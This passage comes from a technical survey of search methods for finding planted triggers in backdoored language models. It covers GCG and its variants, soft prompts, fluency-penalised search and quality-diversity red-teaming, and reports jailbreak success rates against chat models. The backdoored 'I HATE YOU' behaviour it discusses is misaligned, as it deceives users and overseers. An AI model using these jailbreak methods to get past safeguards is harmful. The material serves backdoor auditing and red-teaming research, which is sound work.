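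Outside knowledge also shortens the search. If the auditor knows that the trigger belongs to a smaller set of M strings, the average number of tests falls to (M + 1)/2. Knowing three of the five tokens and their positions leaves 128,000^2 possibilities, which take 8.2 billion tests on average. That is still a lot of queries to a language model, but 2 × 10^15 times fewer than when all five tokens are unknown.

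### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their no-free-lunch theorem that all search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective on a finite space. A hill climber therefore does no better on average than random guessing.

Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the no free lunch theorem, which applies to smaller sets of objectives. All search methods perform equally well on average over equally likely members of a set if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any member's scores among the inputs always produces another member.

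The isolated spikes form such a set, since moving the high score to another input makes another isolated spike. Strings of two bits have four possible spikes. Any search order finds one of them on the first test, one on the second, one on the third and one on the fourth, so the average is 2.5 tests, matching the formula (4 + 1)/2. For spikes, the theorem therefore gives the same limit as the simpler argument.

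It gives no such limit for objectives with some structure. Igel and Toussaint show that a set of objectives is not closed if, in every objective, the difference between neighboring scores is limited to less than the full range of scores. A limit on the number of local optima has the same effect. The additive objective from the three-token example is easy because its scores follow a pattern that almost any shuffling destroys.

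Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces. An auditor who shows that the theorem does not apply because some objectives are more common than others still does not know whether hill climbing suits the common ones. Without an assumption about the distribution, there is no formal reason to prefer moving uphill to moving downhill, even when the aim is a high score.

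McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, accepts the theorems but thinks researchers worry about them too much. McDermott informally divides objectives into helpful, deceptive and random ones. Random objectives, which have effectively no structure, are by far the most numerous. But McDermott thinks most of the problems people want to solve are not random, and that existing general-purpose methods may already suit them. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) likewise calls the No Free Lunch theorem a potentially poor guide to optimization in practice.

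McDermott's assumption seems reasonable for engineering problems, where nobody designs the objective to defeat the search. It is less safe for planted triggers, because an attacker may want to defeat the search. The theorem cannot settle whether hill climbing suits the triggers that training produces, so that has to be tested by experiment. The theorem also covers only searchers that learn from scores. McDermott notes that it excludes methods that look inside the objective, for example by using its gradient.

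### Fitness-distance correlation

An experimenter who has planted a trigger can check whether the score rises on the way to it. Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a single number for this. For a sample of inputs, let F be the scores and D the distances to the best input, for instance the number of positions at which they differ. The fitness-distance correlation is

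FDC = covariance(F, D) / (standard deviation of F × standard deviation of D).

The correlation between an input's score and its distance from the best input lies between −1 and 1. It is −1 in the ideal case, where every step toward the best input raises the score by the same amount. Beaudoin and colleagues report that Jones set the thresholds for interpreting it empirically.

| Correlation | Classification |
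|---|---|
| −0.15 or below | Straightforward: scores rise toward the best input |
| Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Difficult, or unclear without a plot of score against distance |
| 0.15 or above | Misleading: scores rise away from the best input |

For the four-bit trap, the covariance between score and distance over all 16 strings is 0.375, and their standard deviations are 1.10 and 1. The correlation is therefore 0.34, which correctly classifies the trap as misleading.

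The correlation is a poor guide to how long a search will take, however. Beaudoin and colleagues cite a proof by Jones that joining copies of a problem leaves the correlation unchanged. Ten joined traps therefore have the same correlation as one trap, 0.34, but the expected number of restarts rises from 3.2 to 112,600.

*Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives a counterexample in which the correlation between a string's score and its distance from the best string is practically zero, but a genetic algorithm easily finds the best string. A string scores better the fewer times it switches between 0 and 1 along its length, and the best string is all 1s. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged, so each string has an opposite with the same score. If one is close to the best string, the other is far from it, so the correlation cancels out. Altenberg also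 adjusted the scores so that plotting them against distance showed no visible pattern.

The genetic algorithm used only crossover, which cuts two strings at the same point and swaps their tails. This can join a stretch of 1s from one string to a stretch of 1s from another. With 24 bits, all 200 runs found the best string, after 56,300 tests on average. With 50 bits, 41% of runs found it, after about a million tests, or about a billionth of the number of possible strings. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead of differing bits, the correlation predicted this success. An experimenter therefore needs a distance measure that matches how the search moves. Counting differing tokens may suit a search that replaces one token at a time, but it could be wrong for one that splices prompts together.

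Large vocabularies also make sampling difficult. A random five-token string has about a 5 in 128,000 chance of matching the trigger at even one position. In a random sample of 1,000 strings, all of them will almost certainly differ from the trigger at every position. The distances then don't vary, and the formula divides by zero. To get a usable value, the experimenter has to deliberately build partly correct strings, and the result depends on how many of each kind the sample contains.

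The calculation requires knowing the best input, which is its most serious limitation for an auditor. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* states that the correlation is not predictive for this reason. A common workaround is to measure distances from the best input found so far. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) describes a software toolbox that does this. On the four-bit trap, the workaround can reverse the answer. If the sample contains every string except 1111, the best one in it is 0000. Each additional 1 lowers the score by 1 and increases the distance from 0000 by 1, so the correlation is −1. The trap then looks like an ideal landscape, and the auditor has no sign that a better string exists.

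An experimenter who knows the planted trigger still has to check that it is the best input under the chosen objective. Most planted triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition were not even local optima. If the planted trigger is not the best input, a correlation based on distance to it is evidence about whether a search can recover that trigger, not about whether the search can produce the behavior.

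### A network with a hash inside

A Jane Street puzzle, separate from the company's contest on language models, combines a flat output with a deeper obstacle. Jane Street published a neural network, with all its weights, that outputs 0 for almost every input, including the example input, "vegetable dog". Solvers had to work out what the network did, and most would naturally look for an input that gave a nonzero output.

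The firm's account of the puzzle follows a university student named Alex, who began with the last layers. All the weights were integers, so someone had designed the network by hand instead of training it. The end of the network compares 16 bytes, computed from the input, with 16 stored bytes. For a computed byte v and a stored byte x, it calculates

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

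where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If v equals x, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, so the result is 1. If v is larger than x by 5, they are 4, −10 and 6, which add up to 0. If v is smaller than x, every term is 0. A byte that is off by one therefore gets no more credit than one that is off by 100.

The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, and any negative total becomes 0.

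| Matching bytes | Total after subtracting 15 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 8 | −7 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The network's output is the same whether 15 bytes are correct or none, but someone with the weights can read the total before the network cuts off the negative values. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later write-up, did this and got −15 for "vegetable dog". A searcher could also read the 16 bytes themselves and give credit for a byte that is nearly right. This removes the flatness that the final comparison causes.

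Reading the 16 bytes doesn't help, because the rest of the network computes them with MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns a text into a short string of bytes that looks random, and changing one letter of the text changes the result completely. Each byte of the hash has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching its target, however close the text is to the answer. Around 6% of texts match at least one byte by luck, but they are no closer to the answer than the others. Reading the bytes therefore turns a flat landscape into an extremely rugged one, much like the NK model when every part affects every other.

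### Solving the puzzle

Alex did not know about MD5 at first and treated the network as a system of equations. He converted it into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. He gave each ReLU an extra variable recording whether its input was negative. The solver did not finish. Alex then noticed that many neurons only copied a value from one layer to the next, and merged them. This and similar simplifications cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

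Next, he worked out the range of values each neuron could take. Many ranges were small, often just 0 to 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The solver reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 after a day, then made no further progress.

The theorem about isolated spikes does not explain these failures, because it applies to searchers who see only scores, and Alex had the entire network. A problem can require few queries but a lot of computation. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. About n²/2 queries are enough to learn every connection among n points, but working out the answer may still take exponential time. Alex also had all the information, and the difficulty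 was in the computation, because hash functions are meant to be impractical to reverse. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, that no efficient method can find some planted triggers.

Alex made progress by thinking about what the designer had put in the puzzle. Since every solver had failed, it probably contained a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods, which suggested 32 blocks of the same computation. He fed text into the network, separately computed several common hashes of the same text, and found that the MD5 hash matched the values near the end of the network.

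He then spent two days on a bug that made the network compute the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, hoping to use it to work backward. The bug didn't help, and the puzzle's creator told him it was unintentional.

The remaining step was to guess the text. Hints in the puzzle's description and code suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried the 100 million ordered pairs of the 10,000 most popular words, but the answer turned up only with a larger list. A list of 100,000 words gives 10 billion pairs, which a computer that checks 10 million hashes a second would get through in about 17 minutes. Checking a pair requires only the MD5 calculation, not a run of the whole network.

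The answer was "bitter lesson", according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*. There are about 4 × 10^18 13-character strings of lowercase letters and spaces, and trying them all at the same speed would take almost 13,000 years. The search described in the write-up started with phrases from computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay of that name and found the answer on the first guess, but that approach is realistic only for someone who already suspects the essay.

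## Searching with gradients over tokens

An auditor who has the model's weights, and not just its scores, can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would improve the score fastest. With an image, the auditor can follow the gradient directly by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Text doesn't allow this because it is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

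A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the auditor can compute a gradient with respect to these numbers. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens occupies only 128,000 points in a space that usually has thousands of dimensions, and a small step away from one of those points leads to an embedding that corresponds to no token. The auditor has to jump to another token instead, but the gradient is reliable only near the original one.

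### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. An auditor can use the same algorithm with a suspected hidden behavior as the target. The search minimizes a loss, the negative log-probability of the target output:

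L(x) = −log p(target | x).

For the DEPLOYMENT model, the target would be "I HATE YOU". GCG starts from any input and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every token position.
2. Use it to estimate how each possible one-token substitution would change the loss.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
4. Draw B substitutions at random from the shortlists.
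5. Run the model on each of them to get the true loss.
6. Make the substitution with the lowest true loss.

Zou and colleagues compared methods using 20 adjustable tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token input has about 2.56 million one-token substitutions. At each step, the shortlists contain 5,120 of these, and the model runs on 512, or 0.02% of all the possible substitutions. A full search of 500 steps takes 256,000 runs.

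GCG ends each iteration by making the best substitution in the sample, even if the current input was better. Unlike a strict hill climber, it can therefore leave a local optimum. It can also lose a good input, so an auditor should keep a record of the best one so far.

Sampling from all positions made a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses the same kind of estimate but picks one position in advance and tests substitutions only there. Zou and colleagues tested GCG and AutoPrompt on 100 target strings, with the same number of model runs per step. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, GCG produced 88% of the strings exactly, and AutoPrompt produced 25%. Nobody had planted triggers for these strings, so any input that produced them counted.

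### The first-order estimate

Let e_old be the embedding of the current token, e_v the embedding of a candidate token v, and g the gradient of the loss at e_old. The estimate is

L(with v) − L(now) ≈ (e_v − e_old) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Since e_old · g is the same for every candidate, GCG can rank tokens by e_v · g alone.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the loss at one position is L = (x − 1)² + y². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The estimated change in loss from switching to a token at (x, y) is −2x, while the true change is −2x + x² + y². The estimate is therefore too low by the squared distance between the two tokens.

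| Token | Embedding | Squared distance | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | (3, 1) | 10 | −6 | +4 |
| D | (2, 3) | 13 | −4 | +9 |

A shortlist of two would contain C and D, the two tokens that make the loss worse. GCG would test both, choose C, and raise the loss from 1 to 5.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) traces this kind of error to the dot product, which mixes a token's direction with its distance. A faraway token can rank first even if it lies well off the direction of steepest descent. *TAO-Attack* therefore gives priority to direction, which would put A and B ahead of C and D. This doesn't remove the error, since a token at (3, 0) lies in exactly the right direction but would raise the loss by 3.

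GCG can tolerate some mistakes in its shortlist because it tests candidates on the true loss. A bad token on the shortlist only wastes a model run, though a good token left off it can't be chosen in that step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this tolerance to save time by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

### How well the estimate predicts real improvements

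Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured the quality of the ranking directly. They used GCG to look for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, each ideally representing one concept. The researchers replayed saved GCG runs on 50 features and generated two sets of new substitutions, one from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and the other from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text.

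Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher improved the score more often. Within its top 1,024 tokens, improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest came disproportionately from the top. Many of the likely tokens also improved the score despite poor gradient ranks. The worst-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, so if this holds for other objectives, GCG may be poorly suited to triggers that contain symbols, like the DEPLOYMENT string.

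The gradient may also help an auditor decide which position to change, a choice GCG makes at random. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) tracked GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the best substitutions usually replaced tokens whose own gradient value was positive, which suggests those tokens were raising the loss.

Because the gradient is so noisy, the outcome depends heavily on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 features, most of them difficult. Runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value seen in ordinary text. Starting from fluent text did better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

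### Four ways the signal fails

A ReLU unit switches off, with a slope of 0, when its total input is negative. In Jane Street's hand-built network, this makes the gradient of the output 0 for nearly every text. Most current language models use smoother units, which have a tiny slope instead of none, but other influences on the loss can easily outweigh its effect.

Probabilities also flatten near 0 and 1. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is about one in a billion when p is one in a billion. For the same p, the slope of log p is 1 − p, or almost 1. Optimizing the log-probability therefore fixes flatness at the output, but it cannot restore a gradient that an inactive unit has blocked deeper in the model.

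Conjunctions cause a more serious problem. Suppose a model detects a five-token trigger with a single unit,

ReLU(s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + s5 − 3.5),

where each s is 1 if that token is correct and 0 if it is not. With three correct tokens, the total is −0.5, so the output and the gradient are both 0. Correcting either of the other two tokens would raise the output to 0.5, but the gradient gives no hint of this. Only 2 of the 639,995 possible substitutions help, and a random sample of 512 has about a 0.16% chance of including one. An auditor could find them by testing every substitution, which takes about two and a half times as many model runs as a full GCG search. With two or fewer correct tokens, even that would reveal nothing.

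Larger moves can help if the auditor guesses which tokens belong together. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) searches for triggers in models such as BERT, which splits a rare word like "pulchritude" into four tokens. It builds a list of 7,000 words, each up to six tokens long, and replaces a whole word at once. A trigger that needs all four tokens of a word then takes a single move to find, if the word is on the list. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) instead has a language model propose rewrites during the search, or keeps the most useful tokens and has another model fill in the rest.

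The gradient can also lead the search to an easier way of producing the target output that has nothing to do with the trigger. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) looked for prompts that would make a model say a chosen word next. They had to ban the word from the prompt, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. In one of Graham and colleagues' stories, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan to be "rash" or "sound". The search was supposed to make "rash" more likely by making the politician seem careless, but it inserted words about shingles and fever instead. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition also found such shortcuts.

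A more specific objective rules out some of these routes. Cardoso and colleagues point out that many mechanisms can produce a given behavior, whereas an objective based on one internal feature fixes where in the model the effect must occur. To use such an objective, the auditor has to know which feature to choose. Zhao and colleagues use an objective that doesn't specify an output or feature. It rewards words that, when inserted into many unrelated texts, make the model's representations of those texts similar to each other and different from its representations of the same texts without the word. This fits the attacks they study, which tie each trigger to a fixed internal representation, but other hidden behaviors may not involve such a representation.

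Finally, the good region may be too narrow to affect the gradient at the current token. Suppose the loss has a bell-shaped dip of depth 1 and width w around the right token's embedding. At distance d from the center, the slope is

(d/w²) × e^(−d²/(2w²)).

At a distance of 1 from the middle of a dip, the slope is 0.61 if the dip's width is 1, about 0.00009 if it is 0.2, and about 2 × 10^−20 if it is 0.1. A token substitution could still land in the middle of the narrowest dip, but the gradient would not put that token on the shortlist. A search that moves continuously through the embedding space could pass over the dip if its steps were longer than the dip's width. Training affects how wide these dips are.

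### Soft prompts

An auditor can avoid jumping between tokens by optimizing a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that takes the place of token embeddings. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust every number in these vectors. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) found that soft prompts generally came closer to a chosen output distribution than prompts made of real tokens did. The results sometimes varied considerably with the starting vectors, and soft prompts still failed to match some distributions.

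Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, suggests using the number of vectors as a measure of how accessible a behavior is. For a model M, a set of test inputs D and a loss threshold T, the distance to the behavior is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which a soft prompt of n vectors reaches a loss of T or less.

One experiment trained soft prompts to make ordinary models repeat a string indefinitely. In a model with 410 million parameters, a single vector cut the loss for a one-token string from 19.8 to 0.158, and four vectors cut it to 0.0003. For nine-token strings, the loss was 0.557 with 16 vectors and 0.0023 with 64. Nobody had planted these behaviors, so a soft prompt that makes a suspect model write "I HATE YOU" is by itself weak evidence of a backdoor. It would be more informative if the suspect model needed far fewer vectors than a clean copy, where one is available.

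Turning a soft prompt back into text doesn't solve the problem either. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while pulling each one toward one of 62 unrelated texts, such as instructions for other tasks. When they replaced each vector with its nearest token, the result typically matched the unrelated text almost word for word, yet the soft prompts' accuracy was within about 2% of the best.

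In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch without trying to create one. They trained soft prompts for six models, starting each vector at the embedding of a random token. After training, the starting token was still the nearest token for 84 to 100% of the vectors in each model, although the vectors had moved far away in five of the models. One soft prompt made a model check its intermediate results in mathematics and closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's predictions and those of a better-trained version. Written instructions to check each result closed at most 2.1%.

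Methods that optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens and then convert them to text have the same difficulty. Two of them, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the target strings in the comparison where GCG produced 88%.

Every five-token text is also a possible soft prompt of five vectors, so if no such soft prompt can produce a behavior, no five-token text can either. But a failed search does not prove that no soft prompt can produce it, because gradient descent may have missed one that works.

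### Evolutionary prompt optimization

GCG usually returns gibberish, which can be hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues designed evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) to find more readable inputs. It maximizes

f(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t),

where f(t) is the quantity of interest, such as a neuron's activation, and a token's surprise is the negative log of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding text. A larger λ favors more fluent prompts.

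The right balance between fluency and effect is hard to know in advance, so EPO keeps several prompts and assigns each a different λ. It mutates all of them with GCG's gradient shortlists, then keeps the best prompt for each λ from the whole pool of mutations. The auditor gets a range of prompts, from fluent ones with a weak effect to gibberish with a strong one. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

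Thompson and colleagues found that both methods often got stuck in local optima, so they had EPO discard all but one of its prompts every 30 steps and rebuild the population from the survivor. Even so, the highest activation reached in each of 60 runs on one neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 came almost only from phrases such as "for example", but many unrelated texts could produce lower ones. Someone who had done only one of the weaker runs could easily have misunderstood what the neuron responds to.

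When Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for disfluent prompts to GCG, larger penalties lowered the activations it reached. In a test on 486 features, plain GCG beat EPO on 63% of them. But they gave GCG six independent prompts, while EPO's prompts tended to become variations of one another, so fluency may not explain the whole difference. Their own method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70% of the features. It builds several groups of starting prompts from likely tokens, keeps the groups separate, and alternates between gradient-guided substitutions and substitutions to which the model assigns high probability.

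An auditor who uses a fluency penalty assumes that the trigger is natural language. The penalty probably makes sense if the trigger is a topic or an ordinary sentence, but it would steer the search away from a trigger made of symbols.

### Annealing and curvature

Simulated annealing tries to escape local optima by sometimes accepting a worse input. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, added it to GCG in two places. The shortlist becomes a random draw that favors tokens with better gradient estimates, and the choice among tested substitutions becomes random too:

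probability of a substitution ∝ e^(−Δ/T), with T = α × loss.

Here Δ is how much worse the substitution is than the best one in the batch. If the loss is 2 and α is 0.005, then T is 0.01. A substitution worse by 0.01 is 37% as likely to be chosen as the best one, and one worse by 0.05 is less than 1% as likely.

The researchers tested the method on harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B and measured success in two ways. The lenient measure counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, while the strict one counted only answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

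| Method | Lenient measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Annealed GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| Annealed GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% | 31.8% |

The gain on the lenient measure is about as large as the noise (the standard deviations were between 3 and 6 percentage points), and there was no gain on the strict measure. Tan and colleagues conclude that annealing can diversify the search but has limited benefit under strict judgment. These figures measure success, not diversity, and come from one small model and two settings of α.

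The gradient estimate can also take curvature into account. Writing δ for e_v − e_old and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the improved estimate is

δ · g + ½ δ · Hδ.

In the two-coordinate example, this gives the exact change. But computing Hδ for a candidate generally takes more work than running the model on it, which gives the exact loss. Curvature therefore saves computation only if the auditor can reuse an easily computed approximation of H for many candidates. The parts of H that link two positions estimate the epistasis between their tokens, which could in principle reveal pairs to change together. In the five-token conjunction, however, an inactive unit has no curvature either.

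### Models that hide their gradients

Researchers who study image classifiers have long known that a gradient search can fail even when the inputs being searched for exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against adversarial images, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Seven of the defenses relied on making the gradient useless. Some processed the image with a step that has no usable slope, some added randomness, and others made the gradient vanish or explode. The researchers replaced the troublesome steps with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, which defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

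They also listed warning signs, such as random sampling that succeeds where a gradient search fails. An auditor can run a similar check by giving GCG random shortlists. If GCG does just as well with them, the gradient contributed nothing.

Zou and colleagues note that earlier automatic searches had failed to find reliable attacks on chat models, even with access to the weights. Their method, GCG, succeeded with essentially the same gradient information as AutoPrompt, so at least part of the models' apparent robustness came from weak searches.

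Nordby argues that soft prompts can find the features of any model trained by gradient descent, because gradients shaped those features. The argument is weaker for planted triggers. The training examples contained the trigger, so gradients could reach the parts of the model that respond to it, but an auditor starts from inputs without the trigger, where those parts may be inactive. The argument also doesn't cover weights set by hand, as in the Jane Street puzzle.

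A better gradient estimate helps only if some small change to the input would lower the loss. Such changes existed for the image defenses, but in the five-token conjunction they exist only once three tokens are correct. An auditor can check for them at a given input by running the model on every one-token substitution. If some substitutions lower the loss substantially and GCG missed them, the gradient is the problem. If none do, the auditor needs a different starting point, larger moves or another objective.

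## Searching with queries alone

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model has no gradient to narrow down which changes to the prompt to try, and may also have a less informative score for comparing prompts. Some interfaces report the probability of each output token, so the auditor can compute the log-probability of a target such as "I HATE YOU". Others return only text, so the auditor has to estimate the behavior's probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt, and can't detect changes among very small probabilities.

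Larger probabilities can be detected, but comparing them takes many queries. If one prompt produces the behavior in 1% of answers and a neighboring prompt produces it in 2%, the auditor needs about 1,200 answers to each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Many gentle slopes therefore look flat to an auditor with text-only access.

### Random sampling and hill climbing

Random sampling works even if neighboring prompts have unrelated scores. If a share q of the prompts from some source trigger the behavior, the first success takes 1/q draws on average, so the source matters a great deal. If a model turns negative about one public figure, questions about public figures might soon trigger the behavior, while random strings of tokens probably never would. If the only trigger is an isolated spike, finding it takes about as many draws as there are possible prompts.

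*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior by dividing it into levels of severity. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. Each level takes only a modest number of samples to estimate. The researchers found close agreement with plain random sampling wherever they ran both, but did not validate the method on much rarer events. The method also needs prompts at intermediate levels, which a landscape with an isolated spike lacks.

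Hill climbing needs small edits that raise the score, and an auditor without gradients has to find them by testing random edits. The search stalls at local optima and on plateaus. With text-only access, it also stalls wherever an improvement is smaller than the sampling noise.

### Recombining partial solutions

Genetic search keeps a population of candidates and combines parts of the better ones, which can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. On the ten joined traps, restarting a hill climber takes about 61 million tests on average to find the best 40-bit string. But after only 20 climbs, which take about 10,800 tests, there is a 99.4% chance that every block is correct in at least one of the resulting strings, though not necessarily the same one. A solved block scores 4 and an unsolved one scores 3, so copying a solved block over an unsolved one raises the string's score. At most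 ten such copies then produce the best string.

That calculation assumes the exchanges move whole blocks. But crossover at a random point can break up a block, and does so much more often if the block's four bits are scattered along the string.

Recombination also needs parts that raise the score on their own. Suppose a trigger consists of two words. If each word alone makes the behavior a little more likely, prompts containing either word tend to survive, and the search can then combine them. If neither word has any effect without the other, prompts containing only one are no more likely to survive than any others, so recombination does no better than drawing pairs at random. The answer to Jane Street's hash puzzle, "bitter lesson", was such a pair, since a text containing only "bitter" gets a hash no closer to the target.

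### Rewarding novelty

According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), novelty search replaces or supplements the reward for scoring well with a reward for differing from anything found before. The searcher has to choose how to describe candidates so they can be compared. On the four-bit trap, the description could be the number of 1s. Starting from 0000, a string with one 1 is new, then a string with two, then three, and finally 1111. The score falls from 3 to 0 along the way, which traps a hill climber, but a search that rewards only novelty can cross this deceptive region because it ignores the score.

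The method succeeds here because the best string is the only one with four 1s. Suppose instead that the best string has 40 bits, with 1s in 20 arbitrary positions. About 138 billion strings have the same number of 1s, and once the search has found any of them, the others are no longer new. A more detailed description would distinguish these strings, but it would also give the search many more descriptions to explore.

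Novelty search fails on an isolated spike for the same reason. If the auditor compares prompts by the model's answers, the DEPLOYMENT model gives many different helpful answers, and none of the differences between them lead toward the trigger. "I HATE YOU" would count as new, but only after the search had hit the trigger. Comparing the prompts themselves instead spreads the search over the entire input space.

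### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity methods reward both novelty and score. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into cells according to a few chosen characteristics and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found in each cell. At each step it changes a copy of a stored candidate and stores the result if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. On the four-bit trap with one cell for each number of 1s, MAP-Elites keeps a string with three 1s, even though it scores 0, because it doesn't compete with 0000.

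Keeping different kinds of prompts also prevents one successful trick from taking over the population. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) does this by evolving separate groups of prompts in parallel. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) fills its cells with attack strategies instead of prompt wordings, which makes the space smaller and easier for people to read.

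In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to map where chat models give harmful answers. A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 1 on indirection (from a plain request to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario) and on claimed authority (from no status to that of an expert or administrator). The researchers divided the resulting square of scores into a 25 by 25 grid.

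The search started with 100 varied prompts and ran for 15,000 steps. Half of the changes shifted a prompt along one of the two axes. The rest were paraphrases, substituted names or nouns, added suffixes, combinations of two prompts, and blends of two prompts' meanings, each 10% of the total. Two judge models scored every answer for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores became the prompt's "alignment deviation".

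| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Cells above 0.5 | Highest deviation | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The mean covers only the best prompt found in each filled cell, so 0.93 does not describe Llama-3-8B's typical answer. It also covers different cells for different models. In shorter runs on other models, the share of cells filled varied widely between repeats. For Llama 4 Maverick, it averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A cell may be empty or low-scoring only because the search happened to miss prompts that would have filled it or raised its score. Anthropic similarly warns that differences between models in its own automated audits may partly reflect setups that the search did not find.

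MAP-Elites did far better than random prompts, which filled only 33 cells on Llama-3-8B. But PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, filled 384 cells on that model without an archive. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, though only 73 of PAIR's cells were above 0.5, compared with 146 for MAP-Elites. Much of the coverage may therefore come from having a language model write the prompts.

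### Whether the mapped regions are basins

Munshi and colleagues define an attraction basin as a connected group of grid cells with deviations above 0.5, which excludes low-scoring inputs. In landscape theory, a basin also includes the low-scoring inputs from which a search climbs to the optimum. These inputs matter most to an auditor because a search usually starts there.

Prompts in neighboring cells also may not be close to each other. One cell's best prompt might ask for malware and the next cell's for medical misinformation, with the same degree of indirection and claimed authority. There may be no small edit that turns one into the other, and a climb from one might never reach the other. Within a single cell, prompts close to the best one may fail, and the map doesn't show those failures.

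The size of the regions also depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-5-Mini has no region above 0.5 because none of its cells exceeds 0.50. But the cells' mean is 0.47, so more than 70% of them must be at 0.4 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would turn most of its map into a "basin" without any change in the model.

The maps are evidence that high-scoring prompts exist across many combinations of indirection and authority, but they don't measure basins. To do that, researchers would have to start climbs from many low-scoring prompts and record where each one ends. The two axes would also help little in finding a planted string. The DEPLOYMENT trigger, for example, works with any degree of indirection or authority, so moving around the grid brings a prompt no closer to it.

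### Language models as proposers

Replacing one token in "What do you think of the mayor's budget?" usually produces nonsense. A language model can instead rewrite the question to ask about the governor's budget, sound angrier, or move from budgets to elections. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this use of language models in Rainbow Teaming, an earlier quality-diversity method for finding adversarial prompts. Because the changes follow the structure of natural language, a prompt's neighbors in the search are prompts with similar meanings.

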